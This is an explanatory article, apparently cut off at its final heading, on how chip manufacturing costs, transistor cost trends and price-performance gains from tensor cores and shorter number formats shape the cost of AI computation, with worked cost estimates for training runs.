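# Chip manufacturing costs and the pace of AI development

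## What does it mean for chips to get cheaper?

Developers train and run modern AI systems on specialised processors, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of them for months. The cost of making, buying and operating these processors limits how much computation a developer can afford, and using more computation has been one of the main ways to make models more capable. An "AI chip" is any processor built or mainly used for AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own.

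"Cheaper" can mean several things, and chips can get cheaper in one sense but not another. Through 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought more computation every year. Yet the cost of a single transistor, one of the billions of tiny switches in a modern chip, had roughly stopped falling on the most advanced production lines. Both can be true because making the transistors is an early step in production and only a fairly small part of the total cost.

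### From wafer to model

The cost of a chip starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design, builds circuits on the wafer in layers and then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. Defects ruin some dies, and the share that work is called the yield. Foundries sell their technology in generations called process nodes, which have names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm", though no feature on the chip is exactly that size.

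Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that a wafer for Nvidia's B200 chip costs $17,000 from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Each B200 needs two dies of about 800 mm², and a wafer has room for roughly 65 complete dies. Epoch AI's central guess for yield, the share of dies that work, is 60%. That gives 39 good dies at about $435 each, or $870 for the pair. At a yield of 40%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a pair would cost about $1,300 with the same wafer and design.

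The dies also need fast access to data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM at about $15 per gigabyte, so its memory costs some $2,900, over three times as much as the two dies. Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one module, adds about $1,100. Packaging yield is somewhere between 65% and 95%, and when a package fails, the working dies and memory inside it are wasted too. Power-delivery parts, a circuit board and final testing bring the total to around $6,400, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

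A finished module still has to be built into a server. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) priced a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chip, at about $270,000. It also listed what servers need to become a working cluster, including three separate networks, shared storage, scheduling software, and engineers to deal with frequent faults. A data centre supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A developer needs all of this before using the chips for training, which produces a model, or for inference, which runs the finished model to get answers or actions.

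### Four different costs

Cost per transistor is the cost of a working die divided by the number of transistors on it. Tom's Hardware reports 104 billion transistors on each B200 die, so at $435 a die, one dollar buys about 240 million of them.

Production cost is the cost of making one more finished chip, here $6,400. It excludes research spending and the seller's profit, both of which are large. Nvidia's chief executive has said the company spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU designs, and Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 at about 80%.

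That margin implies a purchase price of around $32,000. Estimates of the H100's production cost differ. Tom's Hardware reported an analyst's figure of about $3,100, while Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated roughly $5,300. On either figure, the buyer pays several times what the chip cost to make. Epoch AI puts the typical price of an H100, without its server, at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

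Suppose the cost per transistor halved overnight and nothing else changed. The two dies in a B200 would cost about $435 less. Production cost would fall by 7% or 8%, and even if Nvidia passed on every cent, the buyer would save less than 2%. (This undersells transistors somewhat. A designer with cheaper ones would probably put more of them on each chip, and the benefit would then arrive as extra speed at much the same price.)

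The cost of a unit of computation can fall while chips get more expensive, as long as their speed rises faster than their price. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Many published trends track price-performance, which is computing speed per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is one such series. It uses theoretical peak speed and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, which is reasonable for comparing chips but not enough to calculate what someone pays for computation.

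### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore's original version of Moore's law was about cost, though most people remember it as a rule about how many transistors fit on a chip. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), written when he was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, starts from a trade-off. A simple circuit needs about the same piece of silicon and the same package whether it holds five components (transistors, resistors, diodes or capacitors) or ten, so the cost of each component falls almost in proportion as the count goes up. Past a certain point, though, the added complexity lowers the yield, the share of circuits that work, so much that each working component gets more expensive again.

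The cost per component is lowest at some number of components in between. Moore put that number at 50 for 1965, and *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) put it at about ten for 1962. In 1965 he claimed that the number had been doubling roughly every year and would probably keep doing so for at least a decade. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. He had five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

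The cost condition matters in this claim because engineers can usually build a circuit with more components than the optimum, if someone will pay for all the failures. Moore's number is the count beyond which adding more components raises the cost of each one.

The forecast held up well. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained why the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger dies had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. He credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverer devices and circuits, chiefly designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. The densest memory chips by then had almost no wasted surface left, so he expected cleverer design to contribute only another factor of four. He therefore revised his forecast, predicting that growth would slow to a doubling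 about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law still describes the number of transistors on a chip as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip has twice the transistors and costs about the same to make, the cost per transistor halves. If the chip's cost also doubles, the transistor count still doubles on schedule but transistors get no cheaper, which is close to what has happened recently with the most advanced chips. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore had recognized this risk by 1995, when a piece of production equipment that had cost $12,000 in 1968 was about to cost $12 million. He expected finance to determine the pace of progress from then on.

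### The cost of 10²⁶ operations

What a unit of computation costs depends on what a chip costs per hour and how much work it gets through in that hour:

> cost per FLOP = (purchase price spread over the chip's life + power + hosting) ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved)

The first bracket is in dollars per hour and the second in operations per hour. "Hosting" stands for everything around the chip, from the server to the building.

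If an H100 bought at the 2025 price of $26,000 works for four years, or 35,040 hours, the chip alone costs about $0.74 an hour. If its peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s and training achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 70 million chip-hours, or just under four months on 25,000 chips. At $0.74 an hour, the chips for this run cost about $52 million.

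If the same run achieved 30% of peak speed instead of 40%, it would cost about $70 million, and at 50% it would cost about $42 million. Epoch AI notes that actual speed depends on the software, the model's architecture, the network, and how fast memory can supply data to the processor. Failures also reduce it. Patel and Nishball found that a top operator with 512 H100s typically goes seven days between failures. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 25,000 would have one about every three and a half hours. The formula also applies to inference, but the share of peak achieved there may be quite different.

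SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. At that price, renting the 70 million chip-hours costs about $165 million, over three times the cost of the chips alone.

Most of the gap is ordinary expense that the $0.74 ignores. Hashrate Index, an industry site, puts the full capital cost of a newly built H100 cluster at roughly $50,000 per chip, counting the server, networking, storage and building. Lyceum, a firm that writes about the cost of owning GPU clusters, cites a figure from the server maker Lenovo of $0.87 an hour for the energy of an eight-chip server, or 11 cents a chip. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* supplies estimates for the cost of capital (what the money tied up in the hardware costs its owner), for spare parts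 and for small fixed costs. Stacked up, with hardware and building spread over the same four years, they look like this:

| What the hourly figure includes | Per chip-hour | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | $0.74 | $52 million |
| Plus rest of server, network, storage, building | $1.43 | $100 million |
| Plus electricity | $1.54 | $108 million |
| Plus cost of capital | $1.93 | $136 million |
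| Plus spares, internet connection, on-site help, insurance | $2.21 | $155 million |
| One-year rental contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million |

These are industry estimates based on different assumptions (CloudRift's figure for electricity is twice Lenovo's), so the proportions are more reliable than the exact amounts. They leave only 14 cents an hour to cover idle time, the rest of the staff and profit, which looks like too little to attract anyone into the business.

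One likely reason is the assumed four-year life. Spreading the $50,000 over six years instead lowers the capital cost from $1.43 an hour to $0.95. Owners benefit from using the longer figure. Only months before the price rise, according to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts were criticising cloud companies for assuming six years, because they expected newer chips to soon make old ones nearly worthless. Cottier and colleagues were closer to the critics. They wrote hardware down at the rate newer chips improve, so an H100 loses about 28% of its value in the first year. Their formula puts the chip alone at about $0.96 an hour when new, and the run at $67 million. Nobody can know the right figure until the chips have aged, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported investor data in which even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

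The other reason is that rental prices need not follow costs. In October 2025 the same one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, which would have put the run at about $119 million. By March the H100 and the amount of computation in the run had not changed, but spare chips had become very hard to find. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a transaction index stood at $2.74 by mid-October 2026. At that rate, the run would cost about $192 million.

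So a single training run can have several defensible costs, which is partly why published estimates differ. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of frontier models from public rental prices and from hardware and energy costs, and the rental-based figures were about twice as high on average. They prefer the hardware-and-energy method for the biggest developers, who mostly own their chips or rent them on private terms. Under that method, chips account for 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. The method leaves out buildings, operating staff and interest on loans, so it probably underestimates the full cost.

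Energy makes up a smaller share of the cost of AI hardware than of ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that an ordinary server costs $220 a month for hosting and $301 for capital, while capital dominates the cost of a GPU server because Nvidia's margins are so high. A change in chip prices therefore affects the cost of AI computation much more than a similar change in electricity prices would.

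Someone has to buy the whole cluster before a training run begins, even though the run uses up only a fraction of the cluster's life, so none of the figures above is the sum a developer needs at the outset. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, against $40 million for the share of hardware and energy that the final training run consumed. They also estimate that total computation, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. In the four models they examined closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs.

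## Are transistors still getting cheaper to make?

For about fifty years, each new process node made transistors cheaper. The economist Kenneth Flamm splits the cost into two parts. In the form that Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses:

> cost per transistor = cost per mm² of good silicon × mm² per transistor

"Good" silicon is the part of a wafer that ends up in working dies, so yield affects the first term.

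Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived roughly every three years and shrank the smallest printable feature by 30%. This halved the area of a transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. If silicon costs the same per mm², halving the area every three years makes transistors 21% cheaper a year. Nodes later began arriving every two years, which under the same assumption makes transistors nearly 30% cheaper a year.

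Silicon got more expensive at each node, but slowly. According to SemiWiki, an industry site, a rule of thumb was that a new node doubled the transistors on a wafer and added 15% to the wafer's cost. The industry also occasionally moved to larger wafers, which cut the cost per mm² sharply. The last such move, to 300 mm, came around 2002. Intel expected a move to 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm node, which it introduced in 2012, but that move never happened.

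### What ended the easy period

Shrinking transistors also used to make them faster. Under Dennard scaling, a transistor 30% shorter switched about 40% faster and used half the power. It also took up half the area, so a chip packed with the smaller transistors ran no hotter than before. This stopped around 2004, when faster processors began to need disproportionately more power and expensive cooling. Flamm finds that Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year on standard integer tests in the late 1990s, but by only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

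The end of Dennard scaling made each new transistor less useful, but it didn't make transistors more expensive. Flamm reconstructs Intel's costs from a chart the company showed investors. Between 2002 and 2012, the cost of a square millimeter of processed silicon nearly doubled, but transistors shrank so much that the cost of each one fell by 14% to 18% a year.

Printing the patterns raised costs more directly. Factories draw circuits on a wafer with light, and below about 28 nm a single exposure could no longer draw the finest lines. Manufacturers began to split a layer's pattern between two exposures, which added steps and machine time for every wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and can replace some of these repeated exposures, but they are expensive. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, from Georgetown University's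 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the price of one machine at $120 million and the number of EUV layers on a 5 nm wafer at up to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* gives a price of about $200 million for a more recent machine.

Factories have also become more expensive. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at TSMC's 5 nm node, N5, and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at its newest nodes, N2 and A16. The figures come from a model by Creative Strategies, the consultancy Ben Bajarin runs. One reason he gives for the increase is that foundries previously reused 60% to 70% of their equipment at a new node, while the latest transistor designs make much of it obsolete. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs* gives a higher figure of $40 billion for TSMC's planned Arizona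 capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, split between 5 nm and 3 nm.

How much the factory adds to the cost of each wafer depends on how quickly its owner writes it off. TSMC spreads the cost of equipment over five years and buildings over ten (Jones, 2020, *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*). If the whole $16 billion were spent on equipment and the factory ran at full capacity for five years, this would add about $5,300 to the cost of each wafer. At $29 billion, it would add about $9,700. After five years most of this charge disappears, and Jones, who sells cost models to the industry, finds that the cost of making a wafer then falls by more than half.

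### The cost of one good die

The number of dies on a wafer is smaller than its area suggests, because rectangles fit badly into a circle. A common approximation is:

> dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ 4A − π × d ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of the die. For 800 mm² dies like the B200's, the formula gives 65 dies per wafer if the wafer is usable to its edge, and 62 if the outer 3 mm is unusable. With the same $17,000 wafer and 60% yield as before, losing the edge raises the cost of a good die from $435 to about $457.

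Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 60% at 800 mm² implies one fatal defect for about every 16 cm² of silicon. With that defect rate and the same $17,000 wafer, smaller dies come out much cheaper per mm²:

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Cost per good die | Cost per good mm² |
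|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 614 | 94% | $30 | $0.30 |
| 400 mm² | 137 | 77% | $160 | $0.40 |
| 800 mm² | 62 | 60% | $457 | $0.57 |

A phone processor is close to the top row and an AI chip to the bottom one, so silicon from the same wafer costs nearly twice as much per mm² in the AI chip. If the yield at 800 mm² rose to 80%, a good die would cost only $343. (The formula is somewhat pessimistic for GPUs, because the maker can often switch off a faulty block and sell the rest.)

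Designers can avoid some of this loss by building a product from several smaller dies, often called chiplets. According to Tom's Hardware, the drawbacks are higher power use, difficult engineering and expensive packaging.

Outsiders have to guess most of these inputs. Manufacturers don't disclose yields or die counts, so Epoch AI infers them from public specifications and analysts' reports.

### The dispute over 28 nm

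In March 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-technology company MonolithIC 3D, declared 28 nm the last node of Moore's law. He argued that engineers would still make transistors smaller but not cheaper, because wafer prices were rising and much of a typical chip had nearly stopped shrinking. Or-Bach (2014) cites an estimate that SRAM, the fast memory that sits beside the logic, makes up over 65% of an average system chip, and that input-output and analogue circuitry make up more than another 10%. Moving from 28 nm to 16/14 nm could in principle fit four times as much logic into the same area, but only about 1.1 times as much SRAM.

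Suppose a chip is 65% SRAM, 25% logic and 10% circuits that don't shrink at all. After moving to the new manufacturing process, the chip still needs 75% of its old area, even if the logic shrinks by the full factor of four. If the new wafer costs over a third more, the chip costs more to make.

Or-Bach's company was promoting an alternative, stacking layers of transistors at 28 nm, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Milind Shah of Google presented the same conclusion in 2023 at IEDM, a leading chip conference. Or-Bach reports that Shah found cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm and stayed flat in later generations. Tom's Hardware describes the cost in Shah's chart as flat or even rising.

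Intel disagreed at the time. In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), then head of the company's manufacturing group, accepted that silicon was getting more expensive at an accelerating rate, but claimed that Intel had increased transistor density fast enough to keep the cost per transistor falling on its historical trend.

Flamm suggests a partial explanation for these conflicting accounts. Intel's figures cover the cost of processing wafers in its own factories. The companies that complained loudest, including Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, design chips and pay foundries to make them. Charts from their side of the market probably include the fixed cost of designing a chip and making the masks that carry its pattern. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced system chip cost $170 million at 32/28 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm. The $270 million works out to $270 per chip if a company makes a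 million chips, but $2.70 if it makes 100 million. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20/22 nm node and waited five years for the next one.

Prices also suggest a change around then. In Flamm's data, the Korean export price of DRAM, the standard memory chip, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2% a year to 2016. The official US price index for microprocessors was falling by only about 3% a year by the mid-2010s, compared with nearly 50% around 2000. Flamm is cautious about Intel's processors, though, because the evidence on their prices conflicts.

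Apple's phone processors look like a strong counterexample. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports figures that Bajarin compiled from supply-chain sources. A 28 nm wafer of A7 processors cost $5,000 in 2013, and each die had about 1 billion transistors. A 3 nm wafer for 2024's A18 Pro cost $18,000, and each die has about 20 billion. Die sizes stayed between 80 and 125 mm². If the two dies are the same size, the newer wafer costs 3.6 times as much but has 20 times as many transistors, so each transistor costs 82% less. That is a fall of about 14% a year, close to Intel's rate between 2002 and 2012.

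The different dates of the wafer prices explain part of the conflict with Shah:

| Node | Price of a 300 mm wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $5,000 | Bajarin, for 2013 |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | CSET, for 2020 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | CSET, for 2020 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | CSET, for 2020 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | CSET, for 2020 |
| 3 nm | $18,000 to $20,000 | Bajarin; press reports |
| 2 nm | $30,000 or more | press reports |

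A 16/12 nm wafer cost less in 2020 than a 28 nm wafer did in 2013, although it holds far more transistors. Old nodes get cheaper as factories write off their machines, even if foundries keep part of the saving. A chart that compares each new node with mature 28 nm wafers will therefore show less progress than Apple's purchases do. But even if the 28 nm price is halved, each transistor in the A18 Pro costs just over a third as much as one in the A7, so the choice of dates can't fully explain the gap. Flamm warns that such published charts rarely state their assumptions about products, volumes and costs, which makes the rest of the gap hard to explain.

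CSET's estimates fall in between, with the price of an equivalent large chip dropping from $331 at 16/12 nm to $233 at 7 nm, then rising slightly to $238 at 5 nm. Jones criticises the method for assuming the same mix of costs and profit at every node, and thinks CSET's 5 nm wafer price is too high. If he is right, moving from 7 nm to 5 nm probably still saved a little money in 2020.

Apple's savings also came mostly from the earlier nodes. Transistor density rose by 86% with the A11 and 69% with the A12, according to Bajarin's figures, while TechSpot puts the gains between the A16 and the A18 Pro in single digits, largely because SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking.

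### From flat to rising

Bajarin's 2026 model covers a large AI die rather than a phone processor. In the model, cost per transistor stays roughly flat through N3E, a version of TSMC's 3 nm node, and then rises. A billion transistors cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16 (the TSMC node, not Apple's A16 chip). Bajarin treats $11 as the middle of a range from the high single digits to the low teens, and is more confident that the cost rises than he is of the exact figures.

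The N5 figure is much higher than Apple's costs, mainly because of die size and density. A 100 mm² phone die with 20 billion transistors, cut from an $18,000 wafer, would cost about $31 at the defect rate used above, or about $1.60 per billion transistors. A $457 B200 die has eight times the area but only 104 billion transistors, so it costs $4.40 per billion. If its yield were 49% instead of 60%, its cost per billion would match Bajarin's $5.40.

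Press-reported wafer prices support the direction of his estimate. A post on SemiWiki relays figures of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $30,000 or more for 2 nm. A wafer that costs 50% more has to hold 50% more working transistors to keep the cost per transistor the same, and the recent gains in Apple's chips fell far short of that. But these are reported prices, and part of the increase could be extra profit for TSMC, so the size of the rise in cost is quite uncertain. Even so, a return to the old rate of decline looks unlikely. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), a review of the 2025 IEDM conference, says that improvements in scaling and chip cost have slowed to a crawl.

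AI companies can afford higher transistor costs more easily than most buyers can. A B200 has 208 billion transistors, so an increase from $5.40 to $11 per billion would add about $1,200 to a chip that sells for around $32,000. Bajarin thinks that without AI, the industry would have drastically slowed its move to new nodes.

### Time or experience?

Whether the old decline could return depends partly on what caused it. Two simple laws compete:

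> Moore: cost = a × e^(−m × years)
>
> Wright: cost = b × (cumulative output)^(−w)

In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year, regardless of how much manufacturers produce. In 1936, Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. People usually take this to mean that manufacturers learn by making things. The difference matters for AI because, under Wright's law, a surge in chip orders should make chips cheaper sooner.

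Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law, Wright's law and several others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law did best, but only slightly, because output of nearly all these technologies had grown exponentially. If cumulative output and cost respectively double and halve every two years, cost also halves with each doubling of cumulative output, so both laws fit the data equally well. Technologies whose output fell for long periods would make a better test, but the database had hardly any. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecasts were far off, the other's were usually off in the same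 direction.

For transistors, recent history has been a bad miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Costs tend to fall at a steady rate, but each year brings a shock, and later years don't undo it. In 38 years of transistor data the average change in the logarithm of cost was −0.50 a year, a fall of 39%. (For solar panels it was −0.10.) Leaving out a small correction, the typical error of a forecast is:

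> typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, which is 0.24 for transistors. The horizon τ is in years, and m is now the number of yearly changes used in the estimate, here 37. For a forecast 11 years ahead, the typical error is about 0.9 in natural logarithms, which means the forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.5.

From 2013 to 2024, the old trend would have made transistors about 245 times cheaper. Apple's transistors became about 5.6 times cheaper, so the forecast was off by a factor of 44, or by the full 245 on Shah's account. The comparison is rough because the old series doesn't track one company's phone chips, but such a large gap is very hard to attribute to chance. The trend appears to have broken, which Farmer and Lafond acknowledge sometimes happens.

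Under Wright's law, the cost of making a transistor falls as cumulative output grows. Output kept growing, so costs should have kept falling, though more slowly if output growth slowed. The law can't explain a rise in cost at 2 nm unless experience with older nodes is worth much less at new ones, which may well be the case because so little equipment carries over. Within a node, more output still lowers costs by improving yields and spreading design costs over more chips. Heavy demand for AI chips could therefore make 3 nm transistors cheaper over the next few years and still leave 2 nm transistors more expensive than 3 nm ones.

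## Why has a dollar bought more AI computation each year?

Transistors have mostly stopped getting cheaper, but the computing speed a dollar buys has kept rising by about 25% to 50% a year, depending on which chips and which kind of arithmetic a study covers.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) collected the prices and speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 for Epoch AI. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a growth rate of 33% a year. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, or 40% a year. They trusted the slower figure more, because machine-learning researchers may have started buying better GPUs.

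Those results are for 32-bit arithmetic, which uses 32 binary digits for each number. AI developers were already moving to shorter numbers and specialised circuits, which make calculations many times faster. In a later note on *Trends in GPU price performance*, a co-author wrote that 32-bit speed was "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML", and that they had known this at the time.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared the 16-bit arithmetic speeds of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Speed rose by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%, so speed per dollar rose by 41%, although the researchers found no reliable price for about a third of the GPUs. The older GPUs had no 16-bit circuits, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds instead. The trend therefore includes the switch to 16-bit numbers and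 specialised circuits, which the researchers say raised speeds roughly tenfold. Growth of 41% a year for 18 years multiplies speed per dollar by about 470. Without the tenfold gain, speed per dollar would have grown about 47-fold, or 24% a year.

Both studies give every GPU the same weight, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI avoids this in a 2026 series that weights 24 AI chips by what buyers spent on each from 2023 to 2025. The average dollar bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Until mid-2024, when buyers spent most of their money on H100s, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending. The series covers only twelve quarters and one big change of generation, so it is weak evidence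 about the next few years.

Epoch AI also has to price chips differently depending on who designed them. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large margin, but prices Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips at about what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, since neither sold them directly in those years. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e is 2.5 times as good value as the GB300, Nvidia's best chip in the data. That advantage would disappear if Google sold the v6e at a gross margin of 60%. The difference in pricing hardly affects the trend, though. Fitting the same line to Nvidia's main chips alone (the A100, H100 and H200, H20, GB200 and GB300) gives an increase of 48% a year.

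### Counting operations or bits

Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips released nine years apart. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. "Performance" here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. Other ways of counting give very different results:

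| What is counted | GB300 relative to P100 | Per dollar | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, in each chip's shortest format | 740× | 134× | 72% a year |
| Operations × bits (Epoch AI) | 200× | 37× | 49% a year |
| 16-bit operations | 118× | 22× | 41% a year |
| Bytes read from memory per second | 11× | 2× | 8% a year |

The rows for operations use speeds from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who list the P100 at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the B300, the GPU inside a GB300, at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The B300's 16-bit speed is set at half its 8-bit speed, following their rule that halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. The memory row assumes that the GB300 reads data as fast as the B200, which reads 8 terabytes a second according to *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist.

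A buyer gets the 72% only by doing all the work in 4-bit numbers, and training often needs longer numbers to stay accurate. Counting bits only partly corrects for this, because the B300 runs 4-bit operations 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones, instead of the usual twice. The 200-fold figure holds only at the 4-bit speed. For someone who needs 8 bits, a dollar spent on a GB300 buys about 1.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, not 2.3 times. Refitting Epoch AI's series with that lower value cuts growth from 49% to about 40% a year, close to what Del Sozzo and colleagues found using a different method.

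### Specialised circuits and shorter numbers

Neural networks consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To do this, an ordinary processor repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, fetches two numbers, multiplies them and adds the result to a running total. Dally estimates that the fetching and decoding take 30 picojoules of energy, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed to multiply and add 16-bit numbers.

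In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100. These circuits multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with a single instruction. That takes 64 multiplications and additions, so the chip fetches and decodes far fewer instructions for the same arithmetic. Dally puts the overhead at 22% of the useful work for 16-bit matrix instructions and 16% for the later 8-bit ones. Peak speed rose about sixfold from the P100 to the V100.

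Halving the length of the numbers a chip multiplies can cut the circuitry and energy needed by much more than half. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) explains that the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of significant digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight, so multiplying in bfloat16 should take about a ninth of the gates. The energy saving is a bit smaller, with a bfloat16 multiplication on a 7 nm chip using about a sixth as much energy as a 32-bit one.

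Neural networks tolerate the lost precision well. Lemieux and Overton suggest that this is because the networks draw on large collections of data, in which the exact value of any one number, such as the colour of a single pixel, matters little. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has only 16 values, from −6 to 6. To cover a wider range, the chip stores an 8-bit scale factor for every block of 16 numbers, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits.

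Nvidia also seems to have made room for AI circuits by cutting back on circuits for other work. Scientific computing often needs 64-bit numbers, but the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs has fallen since the H100 came out in 2022, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. They presume that Nvidia is reusing the transistors for shorter number formats.

Some of the extra speed comes from putting more silicon in each GPU. Nvidia's B200 has two dies, each about as large as manufacturing equipment can print. Using two doubles the speed but also the silicon, so it raises speed per dollar much less. The power draw of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU also rose from about 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. The extra power does raise price-performance as these studies measure it, because they leave out the cost of electricity.

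### How much came from each source?

The 740-fold gain in operations from the P100 to the B300 is roughly the product of four factors. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, together with the B300's unusually fast 4-bit circuits, contributed a factor of about 6. Adding a second die contributed a factor of 2, and the step from the P100 to the V100 contributed about 6, mostly from tensor cores. That leaves a factor of about 10 for smaller transistors, larger tensor cores and more power, whose effects the published specifications don't separate.

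Dally has a more detailed split for a longer period. He finds that the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rose about 5,000-fold between the K20X in 2012 and the B200 in 2024. The shares below are in logarithms, so that factors that multiply together add up to 100%:

| Source | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 4) | 32 | 41% |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
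| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 4 nm) | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 8% |
| More silicon | 2 | 8% |

Skipping zeros works only when at least two of every four numbers are zero, so developers have to prepare a model specially to benefit. A similar breakdown in NVIDIA (2023) covered formats only down to 8-bit numbers and included a factor of 16 for number formats. The next generation of chips added 4-bit numbers, which doubled that factor to 32.

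The factor of 3 for manufacturing is probably too low. A B200 die has about 130 million transistors per mm², while Apple's 28 nm A7 had around 10 million. Dally may have counted only how much faster or more efficient a given circuit became, and included the benefit of the extra transistors in the factors for the features that use them. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is a useful check because it uses neither tensor cores nor shorter numbers. The K20X could do 3.94 trillion such operations a second. Epoch AI lists 90 trillion for each GPU in a GB200 system, which is 23 times as many, but Dally's factors for process and silicon multiply to only 6. By this measure, more and faster ordinary circuitry provided over a third of the 5,000-fold gain, and tensor cores and shorter numbers together provided a little over half.

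*AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) looked at ten years of AI chips from many companies and found that peak speed within any single number format rose by a factor of about 30 at most. Here too, much of the remaining improvement came from supporting shorter number formats.

### Huang's law

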